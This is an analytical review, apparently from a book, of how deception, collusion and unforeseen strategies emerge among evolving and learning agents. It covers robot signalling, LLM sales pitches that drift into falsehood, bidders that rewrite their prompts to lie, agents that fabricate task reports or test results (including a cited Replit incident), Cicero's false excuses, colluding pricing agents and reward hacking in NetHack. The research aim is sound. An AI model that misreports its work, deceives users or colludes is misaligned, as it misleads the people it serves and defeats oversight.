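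By this standard, deception can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose a language model makes random mistakes in its sales pitches, and a developer trains it on the pitches that sell best. Mistakes that make the product sound better will become more common because buyers believe them, and the rest will disappear. This wider meaning of deception is more useful for prediction, because such claims change when the rewards change, just as a deliberate liar's would. Someone who wants to assign blame may still object to calling this deception.

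Deception is harder to identify in language models than in robots. A model may write a false sales pitch simply because its training text contained many of them. Comparing its behaviour with and without a reason to mislead helps to separate the possible explanations. If the model has the same facts in both cases but writes more falsehoods when they serve its task, ignorance can't explain the increase.

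### When listening pays

Suppose that receivers gain 1 by acting on a true message, lose 2 by acting on a false one, and get 0 by ignoring either. If a share q of messages is false, receivers who act on them gain (1 − q) − 2q, or 1 − 3q, per message on average. They should act on messages only while fewer than a third are false. When a third are false, the average gain is zero, even though most messages are true.

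In this example, a sender earns 1 when a receiver acts on a true message, 2 when a receiver acts on a false one, and nothing when the receiver ignores the message. Preparing a false message reduces the sender's payoff by 0.5. If a share x of receivers act on the messages they get, honesty earns x on average and lying earns 2x − 0.5, so lying earns more only while more than half of receivers act on messages.

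Now suppose that half of the receivers listen and 10% of messages are false. Listening pays, so more receivers start to listen, and lying then becomes profitable and spreads. Once more than a third of messages are false, receivers begin to turn away. When fewer than half still listen, lying no longer covers its cost and honesty recovers, which eventually brings the listeners back. The replicator equation describes this process as

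dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 3q),

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(x − 0.5).

A Nash equilibrium exists where a third of messages are false and half of the receivers listen, but the population does not converge to it. Under these two equations, the quantity q(1 − q)²√(x(1 − x)) stays constant, so the population follows a closed loop around the equilibrium. From the starting point above, the share of false messages rises to about 65% and falls back to 10%, while the share of listeners varies between 8% and 92%.

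Over a full loop, the share of false messages still averages one third and the share of listeners one half. An analyst who knows the payoffs can predict these averages, but also needs the starting point and the elapsed time to predict how many messages are false on a given day. The swings can die down if some agents keep switching at random, and can grow if agents adjust in large jumps.

If false messages take no effort to prepare, lying is never worse for the sender than honesty, so liars become more common as long as anyone listens. The population does then settle, but in a state where nobody listens and senders have no reason to become honest again.

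### What makes honesty pay

A sender who will meet the same receiver again can lose future gains by lying. Suppose the receiver listens until it discovers a lie and ignores the sender after that. Lying earns the sender 0.5 more than honesty in the current meeting, but a sender who is discovered loses 1 for each meeting that would have followed. If the expected number of meetings is ten, including the current one, the expected loss from discovery is 9. The sender therefore does better by being honest if the chance of discovery is above 0.5/9, or about 5.6%.

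| Expected number of meetings | Chance of discovery above which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.5% |

Reputation can give senders a reason to be honest even when they meet each receiver only once. If customers share what they discover, a seller with ten successive customers has as much to lose as one with a single customer who returns ten times. This works only if customers recognise the seller and believe each other's reports. A seller that can easily reappear under a new name loses little when customers expose it.

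Checking messages before acting on them can deter lying even if the agents never meet again. Suppose all receivers listen, but check a share v of messages and ignore any that turn out to be false. A lie then earns 2(1 − v) − 0.5 and honesty earns 1, so honesty earns more if receivers check more than a quarter of messages.

But receivers have to pay for checking. If each check costs 0.3 and saves the receiver 2 when the message is false, checking is worthwhile only while more than 15% of messages are false. Once checks have made lying rare, receivers save money by no longer checking, and lying becomes profitable again. Verification can therefore itself produce cycles. A marketplace would avoid this problem if it checked 30% of messages at random, even when it found few lies.

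Senders are also more honest when they share the receivers' interests. In the example, lying to a receiver who listens gains the sender 0.5 and leaves the receiver 3 worse off than the truth would. If the sender values the receiver's payoff at more than a sixth of its own, honesty is the better choice. In biology, relatedness can have this effect because relatives share many genes.

### Robots that evolved to mislead

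In experiments, deception has evolved in robots that had no language and no instructions about honesty. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007), robots searched for food and could produce a blue light that the others could see. The arena also contained poison, which the robots could not tell apart from food at a distance. Each robot was controlled by a simple neural network that changed by random mutation (Floreano and Keller, 2010, *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*). The experimenters rewarded finding food and gave the light no meaning.

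Floreano and colleagues simulated 100 colonies of ten robots and repeated each treatment 20 times. They varied whether the robots in a colony were genetically similar and whether selection favoured successful colonies or successful individuals. Useful signals evolved readily when the robots in a colony were genetically similar and selection acted on whole colonies. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they tended to light up away from the food. Other robots still tended to approach the light, and the ability to signal lowered the colony's performance.

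Robots kept approaching a misleading light because approaching light had evolved as a good way to find food. The first generations lit up at random, but robots that had found food stayed near it, so the light was brightest there. Once robots had evolved to approach light, others could exploit this by lighting up away from food.

This history also explains how communication can start. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, a review of research on communicating robots, points out that a signal and a suitable response must arise together, because either may be useless or harmful alone. In the food experiment, the robots crowded around the food provided an honest signal before any robot had evolved to send one.

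The difference between related and unrelated robots fits the calculation about shared interests. The 2025 paper *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes the general principle that evolution shapes each robot's strategy according to both its own survival and the help it gives to relatives. Misleading a close relative damages copies of the genes that produce the misleading signal.

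In *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests* (2009), Sara Mitri, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller studied a related conflict, in which robots competed individually for places at a food source. As before, random lights made the area around the food bright, which attracted competitors, and selection soon favoured robots that gave off less light there. Under the definition used here, this is silence rather than deception, because a dark robot withholds information from its rivals without giving them a false belief.

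The robots never became completely dark near food. As the light became less informative, other robots gained less by following it, so hiding it brought less of an advantage. Selection for concealment weakened until random mutations balanced it. The population then stayed stable, with lights that carried little information and a wide variety of signalling behaviour. The conflict between senders and receivers settled down instead of cycling, even though its structure was similar to that of the signalling example. Knowing who gains from misleading whom therefore isn't enough to predict whether a conflict will settle or cycle.

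### Language models trained on audience approval

Language models can mislead in far more ways than a robot with a single light, and developers have strong commercial reasons to make them persuasive. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training models to win over an audience also makes them less truthful. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real electronic products, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. They were instructed to stay truthful.

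For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini played twenty simulated people with different biographies, who each chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave. GPT-4o checked messages about 1,024 new items per task against the source material. The table shows the percentage it classed as misrepresentation (for sales pitches) or disinformation (for the other two tasks).

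| Model and task | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Also trained on the audience's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Llama, sales | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Qwen, elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Llama, elections | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Qwen, social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Llama, social media | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The falsehoods were often small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78.

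El and Zou report the increases as percentages of the original rates, so some small increases look large. The 57% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation is from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. Repeated runs of the GPT-4o check on the untrained model gave rates as different as 0.68% and 0.98%. People agreed with 18 of the 20 sales pitch labels they checked, which is reasonable but not precise enough to confirm a difference of six pitches. The clearest increase is in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. In the same task, however, Llama became more popular and more accurate.

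The abstract also combines results from different runs. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain came from a run in which Llama trained only on winning messages, and misrepresentation rose by 5.7% in that run. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles giving age, education and income, the models gained at least as much approval on average in most comparisons. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average. Winning approval therefore doesn't always require more falsehood, and the amount required may depend on the audience.

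Showing that the false claims spread because they helped messages win would require comparing how often true and false messages won. Popularity and falsehood could both have increased because of something else, such as a more enthusiastic style that pleases an audience and also leads to exaggeration. El and Zou found that the effects of training in simulation carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. This shows that the descriptions had become more persuasive, but it doesn't show that falsehoods were the reason.

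The simulated audience saw only the messages and never learned whether they were true. Receivers in the signalling example turn away once too many messages are false, but this audience could not. El and Zou suggest that real users might reduce the problem because they can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, make the stronger claim that agents competing for contracts drift towards deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy. They wrote 50 bidding scenarios and tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. In one scenario, a clothing brand wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. Neither bidder can honestly meet both conditions, because one would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but would charge $6,500.

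GPT-4o played a client that read the bids and chose a winner. The client could not see the bidders' real costs and abilities, and was instructed to consider whether each bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements. A second copy of GPT-4o audited each statement against the bidder's private profile. After a five-round session, one bidder reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

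Deception was common before any revision. When the instructions said nothing about lying, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, rising to 90% to 98% after one revision. The share of statements containing a falsehood rose by more, for example from 64% to 78% for GPT-5 and from 52% to 68% for Qwen. These results suggest that revision reinforced behaviour that was already common, so describing this as the emergence of deception overstates the change.

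The auditor's labels are among the better-tested parts of the study. Two people reviewed 50 sessions, and their agreement with the auditor on which statements were deceptive was 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers also chose the same winner as the client 96% of the time. This agreement supports the judgement that the statements were false, but is weaker evidence of why the bidders made them.

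The bidders' reflections suggest that their falsehoods were not simple mistakes. After free reflection, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%, and models identified all the statements that the auditor considered deceptive. But a reflection is also text that the model generates, and it may not accurately describe how the model arrived at its bid.

The reported gains from deception are harder to interpret. Qwen's win rate rose from 8% to 44% after the revision, and GPT-5's from 6% to 48%. The 8% and 6% figures come from contests in which each bidder made a single statement. The client had to choose one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%, but in these contests they never add up to more than 16%. Ying and colleagues don't explain this shortfall, which doesn't occur in contests with several rounds of debate.

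The measures of deception have a similar problem. If each bidder makes only one statement, the share of sessions with a falsehood must equal the share of statements with one. For Qwen, they are 88% and 52%. Until someone explains these discrepancies, comparing single-statement bids with revised ones can't show how much the revision changed.

Ying and colleagues also tried to steer the revision. They advised some bidders not to lie, because exposure would ruin their reputation, and encouraged others to deceive. Gemini won every contest after the honest guidance, and Kimi won 90% after the deceptive guidance. However, the experiment doesn't compare honest bidders with deceptive ones, because the bidders advised to be honest still made many false claims. For Gemini and Kimi, the auditor counted 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session after this advice, compared with about 3.7 after free reflection,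 although fewer of their statements contained one.

Using strategies developed under deceptive guidance, Gemini and Qwen won every time in nine new scenarios. With strategies developed under honest guidance, Qwen won only 67% of the time. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is a general skill, whereas honest persuasion depends on the details of each case. This is plausible when clients can't check anything, since the same false promise works in every scenario. The result might reverse if clients could inspect earlier work or withhold payment.

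None of this establishes that deception is evolutionarily stable. To test that, researchers would need a population of deceptive bidders, a few honest newcomers, and enough rounds of selection to see whether the newcomers spread. In the main experiments, one bidder revised its instructions once, while its competitor and the client stayed the same. Ying and colleagues sensibly chose a single revision to isolate its immediate effect, but this design can't show where repeated revision would lead.

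The fixed client is the most important feature of the experiment. In the signalling example, heavy lying lasts only until receivers stop listening. The client could not stop listening, because it had to choose between two bids and never found out how the work turned out. The experiment therefore shows what happens when competition rewards promises and nobody checks them. Real markets with weak verification may resemble it.

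### Declarations that agents don't keep

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that sent messages to competitors, who could act on them in later rounds. Twenty GPT-5 mini agents played a game of production and war for up to 40 turns. Each had about five neighbours on a network and could attack one of them per turn to capture its industry. Industry and armies also used up a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could restore the biosphere.

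Agents could announce whom they planned to attack next, or that they planned no attack. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 of these declarations with what the agents did in the following turn. They found that 44% of the declarations were false when the instructions didn't mention lying, and 65% were false when the instructions explicitly permitted it. No condition prohibited lying, so the 44% figure doesn't show how often agents lie when told to be honest.

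The false declarations fell into three types. In a bluff, an agent threatened an attack and then did nothing; in a diversion, it announced one target and attacked another; and in a backstab, it promised peace and then attacked. Allowing agents to lie raised diversions from 17% to 34% of declarations and increased bluffs by a smaller amount. Backstabs stayed between about 0.4% and 2%.

This method doesn't need a model to judge what is deceptive, or people to validate the model's judgement. But it counts every change of plan as a lie. An agent may sincerely announce an attack, then abandon it the next turn because its target has built a larger army. Comparing words with actions can't distinguish this agent from one that never meant to attack. The difference of 21 percentage points between the two conditions is better evidence of deliberate deception, because permission to lie gives an agent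 no new reason to reconsider a sincere plan. The study also didn't measure whether neighbours believed the declarations or whether false ones earned more than true ones, so it leaves two parts of the definition untested.

Reputation had less effect on honesty than theory might suggest. In some runs, agents could see how often each neighbour's declarations had matched its actions. This made backstabbing rarer but left the overall share of false declarations largely unchanged. This may be because a reputation for empty threats does an agent little harm in this game. It can take a neighbour's industry by force whether or not the neighbour believes its declarations, whereas a liar in the signalling example loses future income when receivers stop listening.

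Declarations had some benefit even though some were false. When agents could see their neighbours' resources, 40% of runs without declarations ended with the biosphere exhausted, compared with only 7% of runs with them. But with declarations, the proportion of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%, and the number of attacks rose slightly. Promises of peace may have remained informative because agents rarely broke them, even though their threats were unreliable. The share of false messages alone is therefore a poor guide to whether agents benefit from listening.

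### Conditions under which models deceive more

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares many situations to find which conditions matter for deception, though it doesn't follow a population over time. It uses 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts, tools and deliverables, but one adds a reason or an opportunity to deceive. The paper defines deception as misrepresenting the actual situation in pursuit of the agent's objectives. For example, an agent deceives if it reports a successful download after a tool has returned an error message.

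The conditions fell into four groups. Pressure meant the threat of a bad consequence, such as replacement after a missed deadline. Incentives included rankings, rewards and competition for resources. Opportunity meant part of the work would go unchecked, and conflict meant honesty clashed with another goal. Xu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT 5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.

| Type of task | Average deception rate with an added condition |
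|---|---|
| Long tasks with changing information | 87% |
| Using tools and reporting the results | 51% |
| Writing and testing code | 37% |

The added conditions raised every model's deception rate in every type of task, by an average of about 42 percentage points. A low deception rate without these conditions was a poor predictor of a low rate with them. In long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of the neutral versions and nearly 100% of the versions with an added condition. GPT 5.6-Sol had the lowest rate in long tasks with an added condition, but that rate was still 48%, up from 1.5% in the neutral versions.

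The judge was another model, Claude Fable 5. Twenty volunteers checked 100 cases, with five people on each, and the judge agreed with their combined verdict in 97%. Most of the disagreements were about information that an agent had left out, which the judge was more likely than the volunteers to call deception. It is hard to tell whether an omission is deceptive, and this may matter especially in long tasks, where an agent can omit a correction because it has lost track of the evidence. The neutral versions help to control for this, since an agent would have the same difficulty keeping track of the evidence in those.

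In tasks that involved tools, incentives produced the highest deception rate in eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the lowest in seven. These results are consistent with the idea that competition encourages deception, but the agents were reporting to supervisors and users, not competing against rivals who could adapt.

All nine models deceived more when the only change to these tasks was that part of the work would go unchecked, which also supports the argument about verification. Xu and colleagues cite a July 2025 report by a user of the coding platform Replit that its agent had fabricated data and test results to conceal failures, a tactic that works only if nobody reruns the tests.

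Deception was also less common in software engineering, where a program can test the result, than in medicine, law or finance, where adding a condition raised the rate above 70%. This comparison is weaker evidence because the fields differ in many other ways. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception, deceiving in 68% of coding tasks with an added condition but only 36% of tasks that involved tools.

Adding more reasons to deceive didn't always produce more deception. Xu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on tasks with an incentive to deceive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity one after another. Its deception rate fell from 58.7% with the incentive alone to 19.3% with all four conditions, while outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. They suggest the combination made the encouragement to deceive more obvious, which triggered the model's safety training. They tested only one model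 and one order of conditions. If the explanation is right, an ordinary commercial incentive may produce more deception than a situation where the encouragement to deceive is obvious.

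## Strategies that no one designed

An emergent strategy is one that arises from interaction and that nobody programmed or requested. Examples include those of the robots that lit up away from food and the learning algorithms that extorted their partners. How predictable such a strategy was depends on why nobody expected it.

Sometimes theorists already know the strategy, and the only surprise is that agents find it without help, as learning algorithms did with tit-for-tat and extortion. In other cases nobody has thought of the strategy or taken it seriously. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. One concerns Libratus, a poker program that beat leading professionals in 2017. Noam Brown, who led the team behind it, recalls that people usually bet no more than the size of the pot, while Libratus would sometimes bet around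 $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Strong players had neglected such bets because they associated them with bad play.

A strategy can also depend on a flaw in the environment. In early experiments with the computer game StarCraft II, learning agents found that if they left the area where they controlled their troops, the game's built-in AI took over and fought quite competently for them.

| Type of emergent strategy | Example | What an observer needed to foresee it |
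|---|---|---|
| Known in theory, but unprompted | Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Knowledge that the learning rule could reach it |
| Allowed by the rules, but unforeseen | Bets many times the size of the pot | A wide search through the legal moves |
| Dependent on a flaw | Leaving the battlefield so that the game's own AI fights | Close inspection of the environment's code |

One learning process can produce both strategies that people already know and new ones. The Go program AlphaGo Zero played against itself for 40 days and found the standard corner openings that people had refined over many centuries. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own variations, which professionals now study.

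### When the list of strategies can grow

The long-run forecasts described earlier divide all of a population's time among the listed strategies, so they assign none to a strategy that mutation or learning produces later. Adding a missing strategy can also change the shares of the others, as adding unconditional cooperators did. A category for "unknown strategies" doesn't help, because the calculation needs the payoff of every strategy against every other.

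Kristian Lindgren's 1991 model is the classic study of a growing list of strategies. As Arthur describes it in *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications*, a fixed number of players meet in pairs and play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, sometimes making mistakes. Successful strategies replicate and unsuccessful ones die out. A mutation can change one of a strategy's instructions or lengthen its memory so that it responds to more of the preceding moves.

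A strategy that remembers only the other player's last move needs two instructions, one for each possible move, so there are four such strategies. Each further move in memory doubles the number of instructions, so there are about 4.3 billion strategies that remember five moves.

In this model, a mutation that lengthens a strategy's memory copies the existing instructions, so the player at first behaves as before. The copied instructions matter only once later mutations alter them. In the running game, two such alterations turn tit-for-tat into win-stay-lose-shift. The table shows the move each strategy prescribes (1 for cooperation, 0 for defection) and what two players who both use it earn against each other if they make rare mistakes.

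| Strategy | After both cooperated | After I cooperated, other defected | After I defected, other cooperated | After both defected | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat with a longer memory | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One instruction changed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | about 2 |

Two tit-for-tat players who occasionally make mistakes both cooperate a quarter of the time, both defect a quarter of the time and alternate for the other half, earning 1 on average. Two players of the middle strategy average 1.5 because they return to cooperation after mutual defection. The middle strategy also earns 1.33 against tit-for-tat, more than tit-for-tat players earn from each other, so selection favours it even when it is rare. Win-stay-lose-shift earns about 2 against the middle strategy and can replace it in turn. An analyst who listed only the four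 strategies that remember one move would have missed both takeovers.

The same example shows why such populations can look settled. Suppose a tenth of a population of 1,000 tit-for-tat players have the longer memory, and a given instruction changes once in 50,000 births. The mutation that produces the middle strategy then appears once in 500 generations on average, and chance will eliminate some of its first carriers. But if the strategy survives this early stage, it spreads quickly. If fitness is 1 plus the payoff, the strategy grows from one player in 1,000 to 10% of the population in about 31 generations and to half in about 48. Someone who checked the population every 100 generations would find tit-for-tat many times in a row before finding a different strategy.

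In Lindgren's simulations, a few strategies dominated for long periods until a newcomer suddenly displaced them, a pattern biologists call punctuated equilibrium. Shannon (1998), in *Generic Behavior in the Lindgren Non-Spatial Model of Iterated Two Player Games*, found it across a wide range of the model's settings but not in control experiments without adaptation, so it isn't just a result of the settings Lindgren chose. An analyst can therefore expect a quiet period to end, even without knowing when or which strategy will come next. The length of the period so far is little help in predicting its end, because a helpful mutation is no more likely to appear after 5,000 uneventful generations than after 50, unless longer memories have become more common in the meantime.

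A longer memory can help a player who meets many opponents in a population. Press and Dyson proved that some memory-one strategy can always do as well as a longer-memory strategy against a memory-one opponent. But the right memory-one strategy differs from one opponent to the next, so this proof about pairs of players was a poor guide to which strategies a population would favour. Lee, Harper and Fryer (2015), in *The Art of War*, showed that a player can use the history of play to identify each opponent's strategy and respond accordingly. Such players defeated memory-one opponents, including users of zero-determinant strategies, and formed cooperative coalitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

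### How each side's progress sets the other a new task

In Lindgren's model, new strategies come from random mutation. When agents learn, the strategies they find also depend on their opponents' progress, because it changes which actions are worth learning. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* with a game of hide-and-seek in a simulated arena containing boxes, ramps and walls. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers. The hiders had time to prepare while the seekers could not move. After that, each hider received a reward of 1 at every step if the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite rewards. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but received no reward for doing so.

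| Games played in training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
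| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter |

The designers had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage. They had not foreseen that seekers would ride on boxes. An agent could push itself along even when it was not touching the ground, so if it stood on a box and held it, the box moved with it.

The rules and rewards stayed the same, but the opponents' strategies changed. The ramps were in the arena from the first game, yet seekers had little use for them until hiders built shelters to climb into, and no reason to ride boxes until hiders had locked the ramps away. Baker and colleagues call this process, in which competing agents keep creating new tasks for one another, an autocurriculum. An observer could have listed every object in the arena at the start without knowing which ones would matter.

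Rewards are also a poor guide to such progress. One team's gain is the other's loss, so if both teams improve at the same rate, their rewards may not change. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all.

Small-scale tests could also have misled a cautious developer into thinking the game was much simpler than it was. Baker and colleagues varied the amount of experience the agents used for each update and measured how long they took to learn to lock away the ramps. With a quarter of the usual amount or less, training never converged. Fewer stages appeared when the arena varied less from game to game.

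This kind of escalation need not continue forever. Baker and colleagues describe the range of strategies in their arena as inherently bounded and think agents are unlikely to get beyond the six stages. The skills were also fairly narrow. Agents trained in hide-and-seek did only slightly better than two comparison groups on three of five tests of memory, navigation and building.

The designers also adapted. According to Dharna and colleagues, the first versions of the arena had no boundary, and hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The designers then enclosed the arena and penalised agents that strayed too far outside. The hiders later found that they could force a ramp through the wall, out of the seekers' reach, by pushing it into a corner at the right angle.

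### Prices that nobody agreed on

In hide-and-seek, two sides learned to defeat each other. Agents can also learn to stop competing, which harms someone outside the game. Hammond and colleagues treat this collusion as a separate kind of failure because the agents cooperate where people want them to compete. The main economic example is pricing.

Suppose two shops play the running game once a month, where cooperating means keeping the price high and payoffs are profits above the competitive level. If both use win-stay-lose-shift and one undercuts the other once, both charge low prices the next month and then return to high ones. The undercutter earns 3 instead of 2 in the first month and 0 instead of 2 in the second, so undercutting doesn't pay if next month's profit counts for at least half as much as this month's. The shops can therefore keep prices high without an agreement, as long as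 both habitually answer a price cut with another.

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple algorithms can learn such a habit. They simulated markets in which a Q-learning algorithm set each firm's prices. The algorithm keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price, given the prices that the firms charged in the previous period. After each period, it updates the estimate for the price it just charged, using the profit it made and the highest estimate given the firms' new prices. It usually chooses the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less and less often as training goes on.

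The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to collude. They still typically raised profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to what a perfect cartel would earn.

High prices don't prove collusion, because algorithms that had failed to learn might also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both prices gradually returned to near their earlier levels over the next few periods. This punishment usually made the original cut unprofitable. When the experimenters set the algorithms to give little weight to future profits, prices fell towards the competitive level, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

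Language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) put agents based on GPT-4 in a similar market. The agents saw past prices and profits and could write plans for their own later use. Their instructions told them to seek long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, yet within 300 periods pairs of agents were charging well above competitive prices. Seemingly harmless wording affected how high prices went. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. The agents' plans suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. GPT-4's training text presumably covered price wars and cartels, so this is weaker evidence than the Q-learning result that agents can discover collusion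 without earlier examples, although customers would pay the higher price in either case.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They inferred which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in how a station set prices, such as how quickly it reacted to rivals. Margins rose by about 9% at adopting stations that had competitors nearby, but not at those without any. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted.

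This pattern points to weaker competition, because stations without competitors should also have gained if the software had merely estimated demand better. It doesn't show that the algorithms learned to collude. Programmers could have set the software to match any price cut within minutes, which would also make undercutting pointless. An early version of the study reported that margins began to rise only about a year after adoption. This delay fits gradual learning, but it also fits managers slowly adjusting the settings.

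Economists disagree about whether algorithms could learn to collude quickly enough to matter. In Calvano and colleagues' main example, learning took about 850,000 periods on average. That is more than 2,300 years for a firm that changes its price once a day, or about 19 months for one that changes it every minute, assuming nothing else in the market changes. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

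Firms can train their algorithms in simulation before using them, but the algorithms then learn against simulated rivals, and the real ones may behave differently. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn found that learned collusion consistently broke down when algorithms moved from training to a new market, unless the experimenters restricted the algorithms' strategies. Prices also depend on the learning rule. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices were much more competitive when algorithms also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged.

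These are strong objections to the idea that Q-learning algorithms would learn to collude from scratch in a real market. They are weaker against language models, which needed only 300 periods, or less than a year if prices are set daily. The models start with a great deal of knowledge, so they have much less to learn in the market.

### Surprises in negotiation and training

An agent can also surprise its developers while following a rule they gave it. The survey's clearest example is Cicero, an agent that Meta introduced in 2022 for the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate before moving their armies simultaneously. The developers made Cicero's messages match its plans, so it generally didn't lie about what it was going to do. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who took part in its development, says that when Cicero planned to attack an ally, it sent no message, because any honest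 one would have revealed the plan and a filter removed messages that would harm its position. On the next turn it would often apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time. Players often accepted the excuse and kept working with it.

Unlike the silence, which only withheld information, the excuse was a false signal that gave Cicero an advantage, and the rule about plans didn't cover it. Zijlstra suspects that Cicero picked up the excuse from records of human games, where people often use it after a silence. If so, the developers supplied both the filter and the excuse, and the strategy arose from the combination.

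Collusion can also arise during training. A method called PAIRED trains two game-playing agents together with a third program that designs their tasks. One player is the designer's partner, and the designer's reward rises with that player's lead over the other. This should lead the designer to produce tasks that are hard but possible. In one robotics version, the designer could alter the forces on a robot's joints during a trial. It appeared to identify which player it was facing, then made the task easy for its partner and much harder for the other. The researchers never fully established how it told the two apart. Dharna and colleagues conclude that agents that share a reward and can identify each other may turn from collaboration to collusion. Such agents can cooperate only with each other, as extortioners with a secret tag can.

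Dharna and colleagues chose these accounts because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often agents behave this way. Several of the 26 involve a single agent that found a loophole in its scoring, with no other agent to react to. Those are not emergent strategies in the sense used here, although some help to show how much an observer can foresee.

### Unpredictable, or merely unexamined?

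Such surprises may show that adaptation without a fixed limit is unpredictable in principle, or only that the observers had not analysed the environment carefully enough.

Hide-and-seek supports the modest view. The rule that let seekers ride on boxes was in the program from the start, and the designers could explain the trick as soon as they saw it. Predicting it would have been much harder. Someone would have had to pick one combination of rules out of a great many and ask what would happen if an agent held the box it was standing on. They would also have had to foresee the earlier stages, because seekers needed the trick only after hiders had locked the ramps away.

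Past experience with weaker agents cannot replace this analysis. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained to find a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack. It succeeded in 40% of attempts, an unprecedented rate, but instead of exploring the dungeon it stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations. The hallucinations made other monsters change their appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as finding the Oracle. Agents trained with earlier algorithms in the same environment had not found this loophole. The researchers suspect that their agent found it because a language model had guided its exploration towards rarer parts of the game.

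Even a complete list of strategies may be too long to use. When memory is limited to five moves, Lindgren's model is predictable in principle, because an analyst could calculate the payoffs for every pair of strategies. But there are about 9 × 10¹⁸ pairs of strategies that remember five moves, and a computer that evaluated a billion pairs per second would need nearly 300 years. If memory has no limit, the list of strategies is infinite.

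The strongest argument for unpredictability in principle applies when a strategy can be any computer program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It follows that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever defect against a given opponent. Like the results on the difficulty of finding equilibria, this rules out only a method that always works, and many programs are still easy to analyse. Real computers have finite memory, so the question can be answered for them in principle, but doing so can take far too long.

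Outside a simulator, it may not be clear what the environment includes. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic circuit that would produce a steady signal. One circuit scored almost perfectly but did not generate the signal itself. It had become a radio receiver and was amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Analysing the circuit board alone would not have revealed where the signal came from.

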